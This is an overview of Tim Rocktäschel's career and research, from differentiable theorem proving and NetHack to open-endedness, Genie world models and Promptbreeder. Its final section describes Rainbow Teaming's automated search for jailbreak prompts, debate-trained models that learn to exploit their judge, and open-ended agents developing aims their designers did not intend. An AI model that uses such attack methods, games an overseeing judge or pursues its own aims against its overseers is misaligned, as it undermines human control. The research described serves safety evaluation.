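# Tim Rocktäschel: his career, research and views on open-ended AI

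## His career, and his early work on reasoning, language and games

Tim Rocktäschel is a German computer scientist and Professor of Artificial Intelligence at University College London (UCL). He works on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of task. He co-founded Recursive, a London company that aims to build AI that improves itself without human involvement, as Pratty reported in *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* (2026). Before that, he led the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind.

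His view of what general intelligence needs has shifted. As a young researcher, he wanted to build human knowledge into AI systems. Later he argued that a system must never stop finding new things to learn, and now he wants AI to improve AI.

### Career

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Rocktäschel received a diploma (roughly a master's degree) in computer science from Humboldt University in Berlin in 2012. From September 2013 to April 2017 he did a PhD at UCL on combining logic with machine learning to process language. Sebastian Riedel supervised him, with Daniel Tarlow and Thore Graepel as further advisers. Microsoft Research gave him a PhD scholarship in 2013 and Google gave him a PhD fellowship in 2017. He interned at DeepMind in the summer of 2015. From May 2017 to August 2018 he was a postdoc in Shimon Whiteson's lab at Oxford, where he worked on reinforcement learning, which trains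 an agent by trial and error and rewards it for what it does well.

In August 2018 he became a research scientist at Facebook AI Research in London and a lecturer at UCL, and he has worked in both industry and academia ever since. UCL made him associate professor in October 2021 and full professor in October 2023. At Facebook he eventually managed the reinforcement learning team. In May 2022 he moved to Google DeepMind, which he has since left. He became a scholar of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, in December 2020 and has been a fellow since October 2024. In 2024, two papers he co-authored won best paper awards at ICML, one of the field's main conferences.

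His university group is the Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge Lab, or UCL DARK. The lab's page, *UCL Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge (DARK) Lab*, lists Edward Grefenstette, probably his most constant collaborator since the Facebook years, as honorary professor. In June 2026 the University of Oxford announced the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which combines the labs of academics at Oxford, UCL and Imperial College London (*Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab*, 2026). DARK is one of its five groups, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches*. So DARK has merged into BOLD rather than been renamed, and Rocktäschel is on BOLD's leadership team.

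### Prior knowledge in place of more examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. During training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. With enough repetition, the network gets good at the task.

A child who hears once that a grandfather is the father of a parent can apply the rule to any family. In the mid-2010s, a neural network needed many examples to learn the same rule, and it was hard to check afterwards what the network had learned.

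Rocktäschel's early position was that a neural network shouldn't have to learn from nothing. His old University of Oxford staff page, *Tim Rocktäschel*, describes his aim as models that "generalize from few training examples by incorporating various forms of prior knowledge". That knowledge could be a logical rule or plain English. For a dataset named e-SNLI (2018), Oana-Maria Camburu, Rocktäschel and two colleagues collected people's written explanations of why an answer was correct, so that a network could train on the reasons along with the answers.

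There is a good case for this. If people already know a rule, it is wasteful to collect thousands of examples so that a network can rediscover it. Once a rule is written down, other people can also read, dispute and correct it.

### The differentiable prover, step by step

Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017) developed the idea most fully in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*. They started from Prolog, a programming language for logic. A Prolog knowledge base contains facts, such as fatherOf(Abe, Homer), and rules, such as "X is the grandfather of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is a parent of Y". Prolog works backwards from a question, searching for a fact or a rule's conclusion that matches it. If a rule's conclusion matches, Prolog tries to prove each of the rule's conditions in the same way.

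"Matches" here means that the symbols are identical. If the question uses grandpaOf and the rule uses grandfatherOf, Prolog finds no match and the proof fails, even though the two words mean the same thing.

Rocktäschel and Riedel kept Prolog's procedure but changed how it matches symbols. Each symbol, whether a relation like grandpaOf or a person like Bart, gets a vector, a list of numbers that acts as its position in a space. Comparing two symbols then gives a similarity score instead of a yes or no. In their experiments, the score was e^(−d), where d is the distance between the two vectors. Identical vectors score 1, vectors 0.1 apart score about 0.90, and vectors 2 apart score about 0.14. A variable such as X can stand for anything, so matching it doesn't lower the score.

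A proof is a chain of such matches, and its score is that of its weakest match. Several proofs usually lead to the same conclusion, and the highest-scoring one determines the final score.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The question is whether grandpaOf(Abe, Bart) holds. The knowledge base contains the grandfather rule and three facts: fatherOf(Abe, Homer), guardianOf(Homer, Bart) and grandfatherOf(Abe, Lisa). Lisa is Bart's sister.

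| Candidate proof | Its inexact matches (invented scores) | Proof score |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the grandfather rule, going through Homer | grandpaOf with grandfatherOf, 0.90; parentOf with guardianOf, 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Use the fact grandfatherOf(Abe, Lisa) | grandpaOf with grandfatherOf, 0.90; Bart with Lisa, 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Use the fact fatherOf(Abe, Homer) | grandpaOf with fatherOf, 0.30; Bart with Homer, 0.20 | 0.20 |

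The first proof has the highest score, so the answer is yes, with a score of 0.70. Ordinary Prolog would have failed at both grandpaOf and guardianOf.

The word "differentiable" in the title refers to the similarity scores, which change smoothly as the vectors are adjusted and so make the whole proof a neural network. With yes-or-no matches, a slight change to a number wouldn't change the answer, so training would have no way to improve the vectors. The network is trained to give known facts a score near 1 and made-up facts a score near 0. It temporarily hides each known fact while trying to prove it, because otherwise the fact would prove itself perfectly and the network would learn nothing. If grandpaOf(Abe, Bart) is a known fact, training will push the vectors for parentOf and guardianOf closer together, because that was the weakest match in the highest-scoring proof.

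The network can also learn rules, which are easier to read than what most neural networks of the time produced. A person supplies a template, such as "some relation holds between X and Y if a second relation links X to Z and a third links Z to Y", and training fills in the relations. On a small knowledge base about countries, the prover learned with a confidence of 0.90 that a place inside a region is also inside whatever contains that region. It also learned that a country tends to lie in the same region as its neighbour, with a confidence of 0.63, which seems about right for a rule with many exceptions.

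The prover was less good at filling in missing facts. Rocktäschel and Riedel compared it with ComplEx, a strong method at the time that scores each fact separately and does no chaining. The prover alone mostly did worse than ComplEx. On a knowledge base of kinship terms, it scored 0.60 against ComplEx's 0.81, on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. Results improved when they trained the prover and ComplEx together on shared vectors, and they reported that this combination beat ComplEx on three of four knowledge bases. That count is a little generous, because the combination won clearly only on the countries and on a medical knowledge base. On the other two, ComplEx had a slightly higher average ranking score (0.81 to 0.80, and 0.75 to 0.74).

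The larger problem was the size of the network. Prolog is fast because it drops a line of proof at the first mismatch. In the differentiable version, almost nothing counts as a mismatch, and even Bart and Homer match, though poorly. The network therefore has to contain every possible proof up to a fixed depth. With 10,000 facts, a rule with two conditions can be matched in 100 million ways, even before any rule calls on another. The largest knowledge base in the experiments had 10,686 facts.

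Rocktäschel co-authored two papers that tried to fix this problem. In *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale*, Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that the full calculation "quickly becomes infeasible" even for small knowledge bases, so they followed only the proofs with the highest scores, which gave nearly the same answers. In *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020) went further and trained the network to choose which rules to try.

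By then, though, a different approach was overtaking this one. Researchers were training language models on billions of words. These are neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write and code. They learned family relations and much else without anyone writing a rule or a template. The best objection to the early position, at least in its logical form, is that much of what people know is already written down, and a large enough network can learn it from there.

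### Looking knowledge up

At Facebook, Rocktäschel continued to work on knowledge, but mostly used text in place of logical rules. In a 2020 project with Victor Zhong and Grefenstette, a game-playing agent had to read a description of the game's rules, which changed from game to game, and act on it.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), by Patrick Lewis, Ethan Perez and colleagues, has had the widest influence of the papers from this period. Rocktäschel and Riedel were among its twelve authors. Judging by the order of names on dblp's *Tim Rocktäschel* page, a bibliography of his publications, Rocktäschel was not a lead author.

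A language model stores facts in its adjustable numbers, where they are hard to update and easy to garble. To address this, Lewis and colleagues gave the model access to Wikipedia, split into short passages. The system turns a question into a vector, finds the passages whose vectors are closest to it, and gives them to the language model along with the question. The model then uses the passages to write its answer. Replacing the passages can update the facts available to the system without changing the model.

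The method, now known as RAG, achieved the best results of its time on three sets of general-knowledge questions, ahead of models that answered without retrieving text. It later became a standard part of commercial AI products.

Both it and the prover turn symbols or text into vectors and treat closeness between vectors as a sign of related meaning. But someone had to put the prover's knowledge into logical form, whereas retrieval can use whatever people have already written.

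### NetHack

Looking things up helps with answering questions, but it is less obvious that it helps an agent that has to act for a long time in a place it has never seen. To study that, Heinrich Küttler, Nantas Nardelli and colleagues, with Rocktäschel as the senior author, released *The NetHack Learning Environment* in 2020.

NetHack is an old computer game, drawn in text characters, about exploring a dungeon. The player has to go down through more than fifty levels, fetch an amulet and carry it back to the surface. It is a severe test for agents because it generates new levels for each game, so they can't win by memorising a route, which had been a common way to do well on older video games. Death is also final, and Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, put a successful game at tens to hundreds of thousands of turns, any of which can kill the player.

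In 2021 the NetHack team ran a public competition at NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences. Some entrants trained neural networks, while others wrote symbolic bots, programs made of hand-written rules about when to fight, eat, pray or run away. The symbolic bots won by a wide margin, though no entry came close to finishing the game. The result was in a way encouraging for Rocktäschel, who had argued that learning needs prior knowledge, because the bots used what their programmers knew about NetHack and the networks had to learn the game by trial and error.

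Language models then offered another test of the same idea, since they had learned about NetHack and its conventions from text. This knowledge helped much less than one might expect. Rocktäschel co-authored *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), which tests language models on a set of games that includes NetHack and scores their progress from 0% at the start to 100% for winning. The best early model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% on NetHack, according to BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page. The best single game reached the third level of the dungeon.

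Those scores have since been beaten. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, report that the best game on BALROG's public leaderboard, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached 20.6%. Their own system logs everything that has happened and lets the model search the log by writing code. With GPT-5.6, its best first game reached 25.7%. When it kept the log across five consecutive games, the best run reached 40.8%.

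The score takes the deepest level and the highest experience level that the agent reached and converts them into the share of human games that were eventually won from that point. An agent that rushes downstairs with poor equipment therefore gets the same credit as a human who arrived well prepared. The 40.8% came from the best of ten runs, each of five games. The average run peaked at 24.5%, against 13.5% for the same model without the log. The five games in a run all started from the same random seed, so some of what the agent learned may have been specific to that dungeon. Still, this is a big increase from 1.57% in under two years, even though none of these games ended in a win.

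Hand-written knowledge still helps. Cupiał and colleagues gave 14 language models a library of 78 small programs for things like exploring a level or fighting a monster, so a model could call "explore" instead of choosing every step. Average progress rose from 0.69% to 1.98%. GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of its games with the library and in 3% without it. The models in this comparison were mostly small or a generation old, which is why the totals are so much lower than those of Fox and colleagues. The gains from the library suggest that, as in the 2021 competition, knowing about a game is different from having reliable routines for playing it, and that people still had to supply the routines.

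### Choosing what to practise on

When a game has unlimited levels, picking which ones to train the agent on at random is wasteful, because most levels will be either too easy to teach the agent anything or too hard for it to make progress.

Minqi Jiang, then a PhD student at DARK, worked on this with Grefenstette and Rocktäschel. Their method, *Prioritized Level Replay* (2021), uses the agent's constant predictions of how much reward is still to come, and records how far off they were on each level. If the errors were large, the agent probably still has something to learn from that level, so the method replays it more often. It also replays levels the agent hasn't seen for a while, because their records become outdated. The agent tends to move on to harder levels as its predictions on the easy ones improve, without anyone having to label levels by difficulty.

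This method can only choose among randomly generated levels, which are rarely both difficult and possible to solve. ACCEL, which Jack Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues published in 2022 with Rocktäschel as senior author, instead evolves levels from very simple ones, such as an empty room. It takes a level from which the agent still has something to learn, makes a few small random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the goal, and tests the agent on the result. If the new level is also worth practising on, ACCEL keeps it and edits it again later. Over many rounds, the empty rooms become complex mazes.

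To decide which levels to keep, ACCEL estimates the agent's regret, which is the difference between the best result anyone could get on a level and the result the agent got. Regret is zero on levels the agent has mastered, and also on impossible levels, because nobody could have done better. High regret therefore indicates a level that can be solved but that the agent can't yet solve. The method's weakness is that nobody knows the best possible result on a new level, so it has to guess from the agent's own play. In a game with a lot of luck, a bad result caused by chance can look like one the agent could learn to avoid.

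Even with better guessing, ACCEL would have a more basic limit. It can only rearrange the pieces its programmers gave it, so a maze generator will produce only mazes, however long it runs.

Later in 2022, after the move to DeepMind, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette extended the argument beyond games in an essay, *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*. They argued that every learning system, including language models, faces the problem of deciding which data to learn from next. Researchers had been solving it by hand, by collecting a dataset and then training on it. The three wanted the system to do this itself, indefinitely, and to search the whole range of possible data instead of a fixed set of levels.

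## The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended, and his work at DeepMind

A system that chooses its own training data indefinitely might keep learning useful things, or it might keep returning to what it already knows. Telling the two apart requires a definition of progress for a system that has no final goal.

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Rocktäschel and seven DeepMind colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms humans across a wide range of tasks, must be open-ended. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing artifacts that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. An artifact is anything the system produces, such as a game level, a program, an agent's behaviour or a scientific idea. Edward Hughes and Michael Dennis share first authorship, and Rocktäschel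 is the last author.

The idea is older than the paper. In the abstract of a talk, *Open-Endedness and World Models*, Rocktäschel (2025) credits Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune with pioneering it in AI. All three worked on POET (2019), a program that trains a group of agents, each on its own obstacle course. The courses change gradually, and POET occasionally moves an agent to a different one. Some agents learned to cross terrain that was too hard to learn by direct practice, because they had learned the skills on other courses. Stanley and Lehman call such intermediate steps "stepping stones". It is hard to know in advance which ones will matter, so they recommend collecting interesting things rather than pursuing an ambitious goal directly.

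### The definition

Suppose an observer has seen the first t artifacts and uses them to predict a later one, artifact T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error. The definition has two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for any t and any later artifact T, there is an even later artifact T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). If the observer stops learning at t, there is always something harder to predict further on.
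- **Learnability:** for any artifact T, and any t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the history makes the same artifact easier to predict.

One of the paper's examples is a research lab that publishes papers, with a student at another lab as the observer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the lab's papers introduces one new idea and uses all the earlier ones. The student's error on a paper is the number of its ideas the student hasn't met.

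| Papers the student has read | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 10 | Error on paper 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| First 4 | 1 | 6 | 16 |

The errors grow along each row, so the lab's work is novel. They shrink down each column, so the work is also learnable, and the lab is therefore open-ended for this student.

A television showing random static is not open-ended. The observer soon learns that every pixel value is equally likely, and after that each frame is exactly as hard to predict as the last, so there is no novelty. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, but earlier channels give no clue about the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

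Systems can also be open-ended for a limited time. AdA, a 2023 DeepMind agent that Rocktäschel also worked on, trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, and its training favoured the ones it could learn most from. Its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits in both the tasks and the size of the agent's network.

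### From the definition to "essential"

Hughes and colleagues conclude that an ASI would have to be open-ended, because people build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention and an ASI would by definition outperform people across a wide range of tasks. If those tasks include invention, the conclusion nearly follows from the definition. Their more substantial claim is that training ever larger models on ever more human data won't produce such a system.

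"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" compares AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with language models. AlphaGo kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones, and people improved by studying it. It is open-ended, but only at Go. Language models can do far more kinds of task, but they usually learn from a fixed dataset, so an observer who has fully modelled that dataset will find nothing new in what they produce.

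Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone could efficiently collect the data needed for an ASI in advance, though they accept that, once one existed, someone could in principle collect everything it had learned from. What counts as novel and learnable depends on what the system has already made and what the observer currently knows, and people seldom record in full how an idea developed. They would rather have a system form a hypothesis, test it and build on the result, as scientists do.

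Earlier open-ended systems had a different problem, which was that most of the new things a computer can generate don't interest anyone. Hughes and colleagues think language models can help. These models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so they can predict to some extent what people will find interesting. They can also produce sensible variations on an example. These abilities provide the selection and variation that an evolutionary search needs.

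The paper also predicted that the gains from scaling up training on passively collected data would soon plateau. This is hard to check, because the leading labs now also use reinforcement learning.

### Genie: learning a playable world from video

A world model is a network that predicts what happens next in an environment, so that an agent or a person can act inside its predictions. World models might let methods like ACCEL create environments without being limited to a fixed set of pieces.

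Earlier world models usually needed videos with a record of the player's actions at each moment, which few internet videos have. In *Genie*, which won a best paper award at ICML in 2024, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) found a way to build a world model without this record. Rocktäschel is the last author and one of six who contributed equally. The team collected 55 million short clips of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across the screen, and kept the best 6.8 million, or about 30,000 hours.

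The video tokeniser, which has 200 million parameters, compresses the frames into codes drawn from a vocabulary of 1,024. The rest of the system therefore has much less to predict than if it worked with raw pixels.

The latent action model, which has 300 million parameters, infers what the player might have done. One half takes the frames so far and the next frame, and encodes the change between them as one of eight codes, which have no preset meanings. The other half is trained to reconstruct the next frame from only the earlier frames and the codes. Because a code can carry so little information, training pushes it to represent the most important changes, such as whether the character moved left or jumped.

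The dynamics model is by far the largest part, with 10.1 billion parameters. It predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier compressed frames and an action code.

To play, a person supplies a starting picture, such as a photograph or a hand-drawn sketch, and picks one of the eight actions. The dynamics model predicts the next frame, the tokeniser turns it back into an image, and the player picks again. At first the player doesn't know what each action does, but they can learn because the meanings stay the same from one world to the next. Bruce and colleagues also trained a separate model on videos of robot arms, again without any record of the actions, and it learned how a bag of crisps deforms when a robot handles it.

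The first Genie worked with sequences of 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video. In *Genie 2*, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) moved to 3D worlds that a player controls with a keyboard and mouse. These stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most published examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Genie 2 could often redraw things correctly after they had left the screen, but it made odd mistakes, such as a ghost that appeared in a garden while the player did nothing. Rocktäschel is again the last author, and was one of three people who coordinated, managed and advised the project.

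Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced *Genie 3* in August 2025. It runs in real time at 24 frames per second, and a user can change the weather or add a character by typing. Parker-Holder and Fruchter thank Rocktäschel for guidance and support but don't list him among the main contributors. In January 2026 Google opened Genie 3 to some paying subscribers in the US, as Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) announced in *Project Genie*.

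Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) introduced *Genie 4* in October 2026, after Rocktäschel had left, and he isn't named in its acknowledgements. It adds sound, including characters who talk, and uses Google's Gemini models to plan and guide complicated events. It isn't clear whether its worlds last longer than Genie 3's. In *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, Gangwar (2026) reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. But Parker-Holder and Fruchter had said "a few minutes" for Genie 3, and Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction.

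The important question for Rocktäschel's argument is whether agents get better by training in these worlds. The Genie 2 and Genie 3 teams put SIMA, a DeepMind agent that follows instructions in everyday language in 3D games, into generated worlds and gave it goals such as opening a blue door. These tests showed that an agent could act in the worlds, but not that training there would make it better anywhere else. Google DeepMind still lists learning new skills in Genie 4's worlds as a future application.

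Genie also isn't open-ended by itself, if Hughes and colleagues' reasoning about fixed datasets applies to it. Something else has to decide which worlds are worth generating next. They suggest pairing world models with learned reward models to create an endless series of tasks, which would be a much larger version of what ACCEL did with mazes.

### Promptbreeder: improving the way a system improves

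The wording of a prompt, the instruction given to a language model, can greatly change how well it performs. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse et al., 2023), with Rocktäschel as last author, had a language model evolve its own prompts.

Promptbreeder keeps a population of 50 candidates. Each has two task-prompts, which tell the model how to solve a problem, and a mutation-prompt, which tells the model how to rewrite a task-prompt. One of the starting mutation-prompts asks for the instruction in completely different words and adds "there's a good chap". The main loop is simple:

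1. Pick two candidates and test their task-prompts on 100 questions with known answers.
2. Delete the candidate with the lower score and replace it with a copy of the winner.
3. Have the language model change the copy. It may follow the copy's mutation-prompt to rewrite a task-prompt, or it may first rewrite the mutation-prompt and then use the new version.
4. Repeat, typically for 20 to 30 generations.

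The method is self-referential because it also rewrites the mutation-prompts. Mutation-prompts that tend to produce good task-prompts survive, so the search can improve how it rewrites prompts as it runs.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Promptbreeder's best prompt scored 83.9% with Google's PaLM 2-L model. A strong hand-written strategy scored 60.5% with the same model, and OPRO, a rival automatic method, scored 80.2%. Fernando and colleagues switched off the self-referential parts one at a time, which nearly always made the results worse. But the largest benefit came from having the model re-describe the task at the start, so the 83.9% isn't all due to better mutation-prompts.

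The winning prompt on GSM8K was essentially the word "SOLUTION". This is slightly awkward for the larger argument, because although the prompt was novel, it is hard to see what a person could learn from it about writing prompts. The search may have found a quirk of PaLM 2-L rather than a better way to approach maths.

Promptbreeder's self-improvement was also limited. The language model never changed, people supplied the questions and answers, and the instruction for rewriting mutation-prompts stayed fixed. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that Promptbreeder falls well short of the open-endedness of human thought, partly because it changes the text of the prompts but not how it uses them.

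Rocktäschel brought these projects together in *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, a 2025 keynote at ICLR, another of the field's main conferences. According to the abstract, world models would give agents varied environments to train in, while combining open-ended methods with language models would point towards "automating innovation itself". He cited automated prompt engineering, AI debate and red teaming (searching for inputs that make a system misbehave) as early practical results. All three are fairly narrow tasks in which people choose the goal, so they are some way from AI that makes its own discoveries.

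### Objections

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Someone who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing new in a Go program's play. An average player would find it new but would eventually be unable to learn from it. So the same program can be open-ended only for an expert. Hughes and colleagues reply that the question becomes objective once the observer is fixed. If the observer is a group of people, for example, an experimenter can measure how well they predict the system's next artifact. The observer must also decide beforehand how to measure errors, or it could ignore the artifacts and judge the system by something else.

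That reply works well for the definition, but it leaves a problem for the claim that open-endedness is "essential". Hughes and colleagues mostly have human observers in mind. Yet an AI whose discoveries no human could follow would still be superhuman, and it would fail their test with a human observer. They partly anticipate this by allowing that an ASI might find itself open-ended after people no longer do. Separating two claims would solve the problem, though this goes a little beyond what they write. The first is that an ASI would have to be open-ended for some observer, possibly itself. The second is that people should want an ASI to be open-ended for humans, though one could exist without that.

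The case that language models are not open-ended is also weaker when the observer is human, because people forget and nobody can read everything. Hughes and colleagues concede that a person could find even a fixed copy of Wikipedia open-ended until their memory filled up, if the articles came in a suitable order. By that standard, a language model might keep surprising and teaching someone for years.

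**A system can be novel and learnable without being interesting.** The definition accounts for interest through the observer's choice of what to predict. A student reading a paper cares about its method and not its font, so only errors in predicting the method count. But even with a sensible choice, a system could keep proving ever more obscure theorems that a specialist could follow but nobody needed. Hughes and colleagues themselves name this as a risk. The formula also seems to allow the surprises to grow by smaller and smaller amounts forever, since novelty only requires each increase to be above zero.

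Their best answer is to have language models judge what is worth pursuing, since the models have learned a lot about human taste. This would probably filter out a lot of junk. But because the models learned from what people found interesting in the past, they might reject discoveries that would change people's minds about what is interesting.

**AI may not need to choose its own problems.** In 2026 AI solved famous mathematical problems that people had set but had not managed to solve. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI used AI to prove that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier,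 *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026).

Hughes had outlined a reply a year earlier, in a 2025 talk. Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* summarises him as saying that open-ended AI would define problems as well as solve them. The matrix result illustrates the difference. Now that the exponent is known, a system that only answers questions needs someone to ask another. An AI that couldn't choose good questions would still be worse than people at a large part of science.

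This saves the argument but makes it narrower. Open-endedness may well be essential for an AI that does all of science, including deciding what to work on, but it doesn't seem essential for an AI that is superhuman at whatever problems people give it. The results of 2026 suggest that this second kind of AI could come first.

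## Whether open-ended methods make AI safer or harder to control

Rocktäschel and his co-authors argue that open-ended search can find faults in AI systems that people would miss, so developers can fix them. Critics reply that a system built to keep surprising its observer is hard to predict, and therefore hard to keep to human aims. The two sides are partly discussing different systems. The supporting evidence comes from using open-ended search as a tool on an ordinary language model that doesn't change during the search, while the critics worry about systems that are themselves open-ended.

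### Searching for faults

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, then red-team them to see whether the training worked. Human testers are slow, and automated ones tend to find one trick that works and repeat it. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to find many different weaknesses at once. Rocktäschel is one of its twelve authors.

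Their method keeps an archive of test prompts in the form of a grid. Ten categories of risk, such as violence or self-harm, run along one side, and ten styles of request run along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt so far for that combination. The search repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a prompt from the archive and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
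2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell. If the result is too similar to the original, the program discards it.
3. The model under test answers the new prompt.
4. Another language model, the judge, compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. Whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

The judge compares answers instead of scoring them on a fixed scale, because the search could not improve on a prompt that already had the top score. Moving prompts between cells uses Stanley and Lehman's idea of stepping stones, since a prompt that works for one kind of risk may need only small changes to work for another. The search did worse when it had to write every prompt from scratch, and when each prompt had to stay in its own cell.

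After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive led two of Meta's small Llama models to give unsafe answers. For two other small models, the figure was 98%. GPT-4 classified the answers as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched those of human raters 81% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

Samvelyan and colleagues then built 15 archives of attack prompts against one of the Llama models and trained it to refuse the prompts in 12 of them. On prompts from the other three, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, while the model's scores for maths, general knowledge and helpfulness barely changed.

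The 0.3% makes the repaired model look safer than it is, though, because the same search had produced those prompts against the unrepaired model. A fresh search against the repaired model reached 39%, which is probably a better guide to safety because a real attacker would also adapt. This is still far below 92%, and Samvelyan and colleagues expect more rounds of searching and retraining to lower it further, though they didn't test this.

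Like ACCEL, the method is limited to what people gave it. They chose the categories and styles, so the archive has no cell for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody listed. The archive would also be useful to an attacker, because prompts found against one model kept, on average, about half their success rate against others.

### Debate as a way to check what people can't

Judging answers in Rainbow Teaming is fairly easy, because most harmful answers are recognisable. An open-ended system that did science would produce work its overseers couldn't check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed addressing this problem by having two AIs argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge pick the winner. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent.

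*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with language models. Rocktäschel and Grefenstette are co-authors of the paper, which won a best paper award at ICML. The Hughes cited here is John Hughes, not Edward Hughes of the open-endedness paper.

Each question was about a science-fiction story several thousand words long and had a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Over three rounds, the debaters argued and quoted from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges had no help, and others heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

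| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap for the model judge. Human judges also had a good sense of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident on about two-thirds of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. Letting the judge question the debaters made no difference, which surprised Khan and colleagues.

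To make a debater more persuasive, the team had it write as many as 16 versions of an argument and let another model pick the most convincing. This made the judges more accurate, because the method helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer. When judges heard from a single adviser instead of two debaters, more persuasive advisers led them to the wrong answer more often.

The setup favoured debate in some ways. The judge lacked only the story, whereas a superhuman AI might reason in ways the judge couldn't follow at all. The checked quotations also mattered a lot, because without them a debater could invent a different plot. Khan and colleagues acknowledge both points and add that their models had already been trained in ways that favour honesty, so the results may not apply to a model that is trying to deceive.

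Later studies have had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised the accuracy of people judging claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. The gain was about the same for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found a benefit for human judges, but none for weaker AI judges. That is a problem because people don't have time to judge everything an AI produces.

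*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests why AI judges sometimes fail to benefit from debate. On code and logic problems, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just accepting them. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement.

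It is also unclear whether persuasion would keep favouring the truth if developers trained models to win debates. Khan and colleagues only selected the best of several arguments. In a 2026 study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Wells and colleagues did train debaters, using a weaker AI as the judge. Accuracy on maths problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that people have weaknesses too. However, its experiments used only debates in which a rhetorical trick had already swayed an AI judge, so they can't show how common the problem is.

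### Why an open-ended system is hard to steer

An early argument that open-ended methods make AI harder to control came partly from two of the field's pioneers. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) describe a basic tension between creativity and control.

In most machine learning, designers specify roughly what they want, such as a high score on a test, and train a system to achieve it. In open-ended search, they only set up conditions that they hope will produce what they want. The resulting agents may develop their own aims, which can differ from both what the search rewarded and what the designers intended.

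Biological evolution is the standard example. It favoured organisms that survived and reproduced, and eventually it produced people, who enjoy sex but invented birth control to avoid pregnancy. That result would satisfy someone who wanted intelligence but not someone who wanted creatures devoted to having as many offspring as possible. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy, who can change the incentives but doesn't choose the products.

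Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard this independence as entirely bad. Much of what people value, including art and justice, exists because humans stopped following evolution's incentives, and artificial agents might also come to care about better things than their training rewarded. But relying on this would leave a lot to chance. Ecoffet and colleagues connect the possibility to the unsettled philosophical question of whether there are moral truths that any sufficiently rational agent would come to accept.

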